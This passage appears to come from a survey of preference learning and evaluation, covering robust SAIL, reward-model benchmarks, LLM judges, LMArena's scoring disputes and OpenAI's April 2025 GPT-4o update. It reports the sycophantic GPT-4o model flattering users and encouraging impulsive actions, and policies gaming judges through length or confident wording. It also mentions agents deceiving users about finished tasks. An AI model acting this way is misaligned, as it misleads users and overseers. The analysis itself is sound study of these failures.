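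Let $h$ be the difference between the two responses' values of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ if the judge picks the first response and $-\log\sigma(-\beta h)$ otherwise. These two values differ by exactly $\beta h$, so shifting the preference probability by $\rho$ in the unfavourable direction adds $\rho\beta|h|$. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$L_{\mathrm{robust}}=L_{\mathrm{SAIL}}+\rho\beta\,\mathbb{E}|h|.$$

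The learner can compute this without searching through possible judges. Li and colleagues prove convergence only for a fixed list of responses and a policy with a simple linear form, though the formula applies more widely. Their proof guarantees only that the learner reaches a point where small changes bring little further improvement.

The penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. For one fixed pair with an observed preference $p$ above one half, the best implied probability is $p-\rho$ or one half, whichever is larger. With $\rho=0.1$, the learner treats a preference of 66% as 56%, and one of 58% as 50%, which is no preference.

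The experiment used 12 fixed responses per prompt and a synthetic judge biased by up to 7.5 percentage points towards redundant text. A policy identical to the reference model has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.6931.

| Training | Loss under true preferences | Loss in the worst case | Average $\lvert h\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust SAIL | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
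| SAIL with a tuned KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |

The robust policy was stable because it had learned almost nothing, with odds between two responses that typically differed from the reference model's by about a quarter of a percent. An ordinary KL penalty did nearly as well. Li and colleagues also tried much smaller values of $\rho$. Setting $\rho$ to one-fortieth of the judge's actual maximum bias kept the true reward within 0.001 of that from ordinary training, but gave weaker protection.

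The method can't cover large errors such as those caused by hidden groups. In the 70–30 example, the pooled probability is 0.66 and the minority's is 0.1, so covering the minority would require $\rho=0.56$. But the theory requires $\rho$ to be smaller than the lowest preference probability, which is 0.34 for this pair.

### Which errors an uncertainty estimate can reveal

An epistemic uncertainty estimate measures how much plausible models of one kind differ, so it can reveal a lack of data but not an error that all of those models must make. It can reveal missing answers if the software counts the answers received instead of the questions asked. It can't reveal a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, when every model gives each response a single score. If the models can represent cycles, their predictions about A and C can still differ after training on the other two pairs,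 which gives the learner a reason to ask about that pair.

Hidden groups of judges cause a similar problem. Models without a term for the judge all converge on the same estimate, 0.66, whereas a mixture model remains uncertain about which group a new judge belongs to. False answers lower the estimated uncertainty as much as true ones do. Changes in preferences over time go undetected unless the model gives older comparisons less weight. Random mistakes appear as aleatoric uncertainty and cannot be distinguished from real disagreement.

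Finding these errors requires a test of the model itself. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) separates preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. In the cycle at the start of the section, they sum to 2.1. With 100 judgements per pair, the standard error of that sum is 0.37, so 300 judgements are enough to reject the model. The model can also fit poorly without a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 80% of the time, the order is consistent, but under Bradley-Terry the first two rates imply that A should beat C 94% of the time.

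This test needs all three pairs from a set of three responses. In the DeepMind experiments, every prompt was unique and the judge saw one pair per prompt, so the data contained no complete sets. A developer who wants to detect such errors has to use part of the budget on complete sets and on repeated questions to the same judges, even when the learner's uncertainty estimates would not select those questions.

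## Measuring whether the trained model follows human preferences and values

Regret is the most exact measure of an online learner and the one furthest from people. Lu and colleagues average it over $T$ rounds:

$$R(T)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c_t^\top\theta_{\text{best}}-c_t^\top\theta_{\text{chosen}}\big)$$

The best option in context $c_t$ is the one an oracle with the true weights would pick. Nobody knows the true weights of real people, so a researcher can compute exact regret only in a simulation. Low regret means the algorithm learns preferences of the assumed form efficiently, but it is not evidence that people's preferences have that form. A researcher can also make a method look good by choosing a simulation that suits it.

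### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Held-out accuracy measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the judge chose, using real judgements that the developer set aside during training.

Disagreement between people limits the measured accuracy of a reward model. If 75% of judges favour the same response in each pair, even a model that assigns every response its true score predicts only 75% of their choices correctly. An accuracy of 72% would then be close to the best possible. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores, which matters in reinforcement learning, and it covers only the kinds of response in the dataset.

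A reward model can predict many preferences from length alone. If judges choose the longer response in 65% of pairs, a program that scores responses by word count is 65% accurate, and a policy trained on those scores learns to write longer responses. The developer can detect this by measuring accuracy separately on the pairs in which the judge chose the shorter response, because the word-counting program gets all of those wrong.

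### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models mostly on whether they recognize correct answers. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, one of which is correct, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

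A sixth group, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six group scores, so each of the 160 prompts on precise instructions counts about three times as much as each of the 495 on staying on topic. Many leading reward models scored around 42% on precise instructions, where the 95% margin of error is nearly eight points.

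Malik and colleagues based the benchmark's labels on correctness rather than votes because preferences are subjective. The benchmark therefore provides little information about the tone, humour or amount of detail people like. Two language models decided which responses were factually accurate, so the labels also depend on model judgement.

A reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it picks the best of several responses better than it predicts how well it works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of sixteen responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, and the results correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Those with scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as they matched the policy's starting model and training prompts.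 Some reward models with top scores did much worse because they came from a different starting model. Developers can therefore treat a low score as a warning, but they can't choose a reward model for reinforcement learning by its rank.

Developers can also tune their reward models to a benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' models than for their own, a possible sign of such tuning.

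### Language models as judges

In the standard form of AlpacaEval 2, the policy answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that it wrote itself. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo assigns to the policy's answer being better.

Longer answers tend to win, so the length-adjusted win rate comes from a logistic regression that includes the difference in length and predicts the win rate at equal length. Suppose a policy wins 60% of the time, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and the regression attributes 0.5 of that to length. The adjusted win rate is then $\sigma(0.41-0.5)$, or 48%. The adjustment doesn't cover headings, lists or a confident tone, so a developer can still raise the score with those. It can also understate a policy's quality if some of its answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

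Language-model judges also tend to favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, from 2024, reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could to some extent tell their own text from other text. Fine-tuning that made a model better at this also made it favour its own text more. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, ask whether such judges are biased or strong models write better answers. Human votes on the same kind of choice help to separate the two explanations. In September 2026, the company Arena reported that language-model judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. For example, if people chose a model's responses 40% of the time, the model itself would choose them 68% of the time. If human votes are the standard, better writing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

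In AlpacaEval 2, this bias would lower the win rate of most policies, because the judge wrote the competing answers. It could raise the win rate of a policy trained on text from GPT-4 models.

The best evidence for simulated judges comes from the same company, Arena. It trained a reward model on millions of human votes, then used it to judge new language models and compute their *AutoEval* scores. In a test on models released after April 2026, the AutoEval ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. When two models were more than ten points apart on Arena's scale, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time. A ten-point lead corresponds to winning only 51.4% of direct votes. A simulated judge can thus be wrong about many single votes and still rank models well, because its errors partly cancel over thousands of prompts.

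However, Arena reported these figures itself, and they don't show that the judge would stay accurate for a policy trained to maximize its scores. That training reinforces responses the judge overrates, so the judge's errors no longer cancel out.

### One judge for training and testing

Asghari and colleagues used one simulator for both training and scoring, so part of their measured gain could come from exploiting its errors. Testing on new prompts doesn't prevent this, since the simulator applies the same preferences to every prompt.

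In an invented example, the simulator's score is the sum of what people value and a liking for confident wording that people don't share. Two methods each train a policy on the simulator's choices:

| Method | Gain that people value | Gain that only the simulator values | Win rate by the simulator | Win rate by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 69% | 67% |

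The simulator ranks A first, while people would rank B first. More test prompts would narrow the margins of error around 73% and 69% without changing the order.

The simulated result is still valid for the narrower question of how many comparisons an algorithm needs to learn a given judge's preferences. Asghari and colleagues used a simulator much larger than their policies so that its choices would be complex, like those of people. This makes it more plausible that the reduction in comparisons carries over to human judges, but it doesn't replace testing with them.

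A second simulated judge can reveal the first judge's errors if a different developer built it from different human judgements, because the two judges are then less likely to make the same errors.

### Win rates from people

With human raters, the win rate directly measures which answers people choose. Suppose the trained model wins 550 of 1,000 independent comparisons with the starting model. The win rate is 55%, and its 95% margin of error is

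$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{1000}}=0.031,$$

or about three percentage points. The interval runs from 52% to 58%, so people probably do prefer the trained model. Halving the margin would take 4,000 comparisons.

The formula understates the margin of error when the comparisons are not independent. If 50 people each judge 20 pairs, and each person's answers have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is $1+19\times0.1=2.9$ times as large. The margin grows to 5.2 points, and the interval includes 50%.

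Using human raters doesn't remove length bias, as the PRISM follow-up showed. Raters may also miss a false claim if it would take ten minutes to check. A policy can therefore win more human votes through length, flattery or confident errors.

### A better comparison of two methods

To test whether active selection saves human judgements, a developer could train two systems that differ only in how they select pairs, giving each the same number of human labels. That number should include the labels used for tuning. For offline training, Asghari and colleagues stored the policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the best win rate on 1,000 test prompts. For a run with 200,000 comparisons, this means evaluating about 20 policies, which requires about 20,000 judgements in addition to the training comparisons. A simulator can supply these easily, but people would have to make as many judgements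 as the exploring system's entire training set contains.

The two systems should also be alike in other respects. Asghari and colleagues gave only the exploring system a larger reward head, but they report that a larger head didn't improve the other methods, so head size alone probably doesn't explain the lead.

Each method needs several training runs with different random seeds. For the final test, people who took no part in the training compare the two systems' answers directly, in random order and without knowing which system wrote each one. Comparing each system only with the starting model is less efficient, because the margin of error on the difference between two independent win rates is about 1.4 times the margin on either rate.

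Suppose a developer runs each of two methods five times and collects 400 comparisons for each pair of runs. The first method wins 52%, 58%, 55%, 60% and 50% of them, an average of 55%. Treating all 2,000 judgements as independent gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, but the five results vary more than that implies. An interval based on their spread has a margin of 5.1 points, so the developer couldn't yet conclude that the first method is better. At one minute per judgement, this test takes about 33 hours of people's time, which is not enough to justify skipping it. Reporting answer lengths and the results from a separate simulated judge would help explain any difference.

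### LMArena's votes, scores and intervals

The largest public set of human comparisons comes from Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Arena reports that visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026. The votes arrive one at a time, and voters don't know which two models they are comparing.

Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and puts them on a scale where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of direct comparisons. For a model with $N$ votes against equally strong opponents whose scores are well known, the 95% margin of error is roughly $680/\sqrt N$ points, or 22 points after 1,000 votes and 7 after 10,000.

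The published intervals use what statisticians call a *sandwich* formula, as Arena explains:

$$\text{covariance}=\frac{H^{-1}GH^{-1}}{N}$$

Here $H$ is the average information per vote under the Bradley-Terry model, and $G$ measures how much the votes' contributions to the fit actually vary. If the model is correct, $G$ equals $H$ and the result is the usual formula. The interval still has roughly the right width for the best-fitting scores when the model is wrong, but those scores can misrepresent cyclic preferences or a population whose preferences are divided.

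A 95% interval also assumes that the number of votes doesn't depend on the results. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model enters the leaderboard when its rating has stabilized, after at least 1,000 votes. If a reader then checks the ranking daily until one model's interval rises above another's, the chance of a false lead is greater than 5%.

In 2024, the organizers proposed sending more votes to the pairs with the most uncertain results, a form of active selection, but they have since moved away from that idea. In 2025, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explained that the site showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. The current policy gives public models roughly equal chances of being shown, with some adjustments.

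Unequal sampling matters because no single score predicts a model's results against every opponent. If a model does unusually well against one rival, meeting that rival more often raises the model's score. Arena corrects for this by reweighting the votes. For example, votes on a pair that is five times as likely to appear as another can each count one-fifth as much. Arena concludes that its scores are unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are. But if earlier votes influence which models appear, the scores can be biased in finite samples even with correct weights.

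### The dispute over the leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

If a company tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score is inflated even if the versions are equally good. In a live test, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena correctly replied that the intervals overlap. Chance alone would often produce such a gap, and a company that publishes only the higher score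 benefits from it.

The two sides disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, and the highest of 50 independent errors averages 2.2 standard errors, or about 14 points. New votes after release remove this inflation.

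A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require the versions to differ considerably in how much visitors like them. Selecting the most popular one then gives a real and lasting advantage in votes. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. But the version visitors like most may not be the most accurate or useful. An example is Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison, a software developer, objected that LMArena's first replies to the paper didn't address the selective publication of private results.

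Singh and colleagues also criticized unequal access to Arena data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain in human votes. It does show how much a model can gain from training on prompts like those in the test.

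The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had largely stopped appearing in votes, while the official list of retired models had 47 names. When old models disappear, the software has to compare them with new ones through chains of other models, and any errors in the Bradley-Terry model carry over into those comparisons.

Arena now publishes a list of retired models and marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct the inflation due to chance, but companies can still test several private versions and release the one that voters like best.

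### Adding facts to votes

In July 2026, Arena began to measure factual accuracy, which voters often can't judge. Software extracts checkable claims from the two answers, search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins a separate comparison on accuracy. The leaderboard can combine votes and accuracy results in one Bradley-Terry fit, with a default weight of 25% for accuracy.

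Across models, accuracy scores had only a weak positive correlation with scores from human votes, and most of the top models by votes lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. This is some of the clearest evidence that people's votes don't reliably track accuracy, although it relies on automated fact-checking. Accuracy alone would also be a poor target, because a model could avoid false claims by refusing to make any claims.

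### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which can make flattery worse in some cases.

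Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

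A/B tests come closest to measuring effects on users, because they involve real people with their own problems. OpenAI's tests recorded ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Flattery can improve all three, and none of them measures whether a user made a worse decision after the model praised a bad plan. Better uncertainty estimates wouldn't have helped either. What users approved of differed from what was good for them, and more ratings would have reduced uncertainty only about what they approved of.

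OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A developer can measure the gap between short-term feedback and long-term satisfaction by asking the same people twice. Suppose 1,000 users compare a flattering review of their business plan with a critical one, and 600 prefer the flattering review. A month later, after trying the plan, 300 of those 600 prefer the critical review, and 100 of the other 400 prefer the flattering one. Support for flattery has fallen from 60% to 40%, a 20-point drop with a margin of error of about four points. The second answer is also imperfect evidence, because people can misjudge why a plan failed, and those who reply after a month may differ from those who don't.

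### Whose preferences count

Arena counts the votes of whoever visits the site, while companies with paid annotators count the judgements of people they have selected and instructed. The best argument for letting users decide is that they know what they asked for and are affected by the answer. A company that overrules them replaces their judgement with its own without having been elected to do so.

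The best argument against judging a model by its users' votes is that its answers also affect people who never vote. A user who asks for a fake product review prefers the more convincing one, which harms the people who read it. No number of comparisons by such users will reveal that harm. A representative panel would include those readers, but pooling its votes can still override a minority with strong reasons for its view.

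The case for measuring a model against its users' own preferences is strongest for matters such as tone and detail, where one person's choice doesn't harm others and a personalized model can give different people different answers. When an answer can harm someone else, there is the most reason to use the preferences of a wider group. Many requests fall in between, such as a request for help persuading a relative.

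### Whether comparisons can express values

Defenders of comparisons can argue that people's values must affect some of their choices. Someone who cares about honesty, for example, can choose the honest answer over the flattering one. If judges lack information, the developer can give them more time, a fact-check or the arguments on both sides. Judges can also compare whole conversations or written principles instead of single answers. On this view, the GPT-4o update is evidence only against quick ratings.

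Two people may choose the same answer, one because it is true and the other because it is flattering, and the learner will record the same data for both. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how well models do in long tasks with serious consequences.

Some values also concern patterns across many answers, which no single pair of answers can show. A model that recommends the same newspaper to everyone may give each person a reasonable answer and still harm public debate. Other values are limits that people don't want to trade against anything else. A reward model with finite scores always allows such a trade, because enough extra helpfulness can outweigh any penalty.

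Developers can directly check whether a model stays within some limits. In October 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announced an index of how often AI agents take unauthorized actions, make false attributions or deceive users about having finished a task. Such tests don't depend on whether a user liked the result, but someone still has to decide which actions count as violations.

Better-informed comparisons could capture much more than today's quick votes do, as the defenders say, but comparing answers doesn't determine how much weight each measure should get. Arena chose the default weight of 25% for accuracy, and OpenAI chose how much users' ratings counted in the GPT-4o update.
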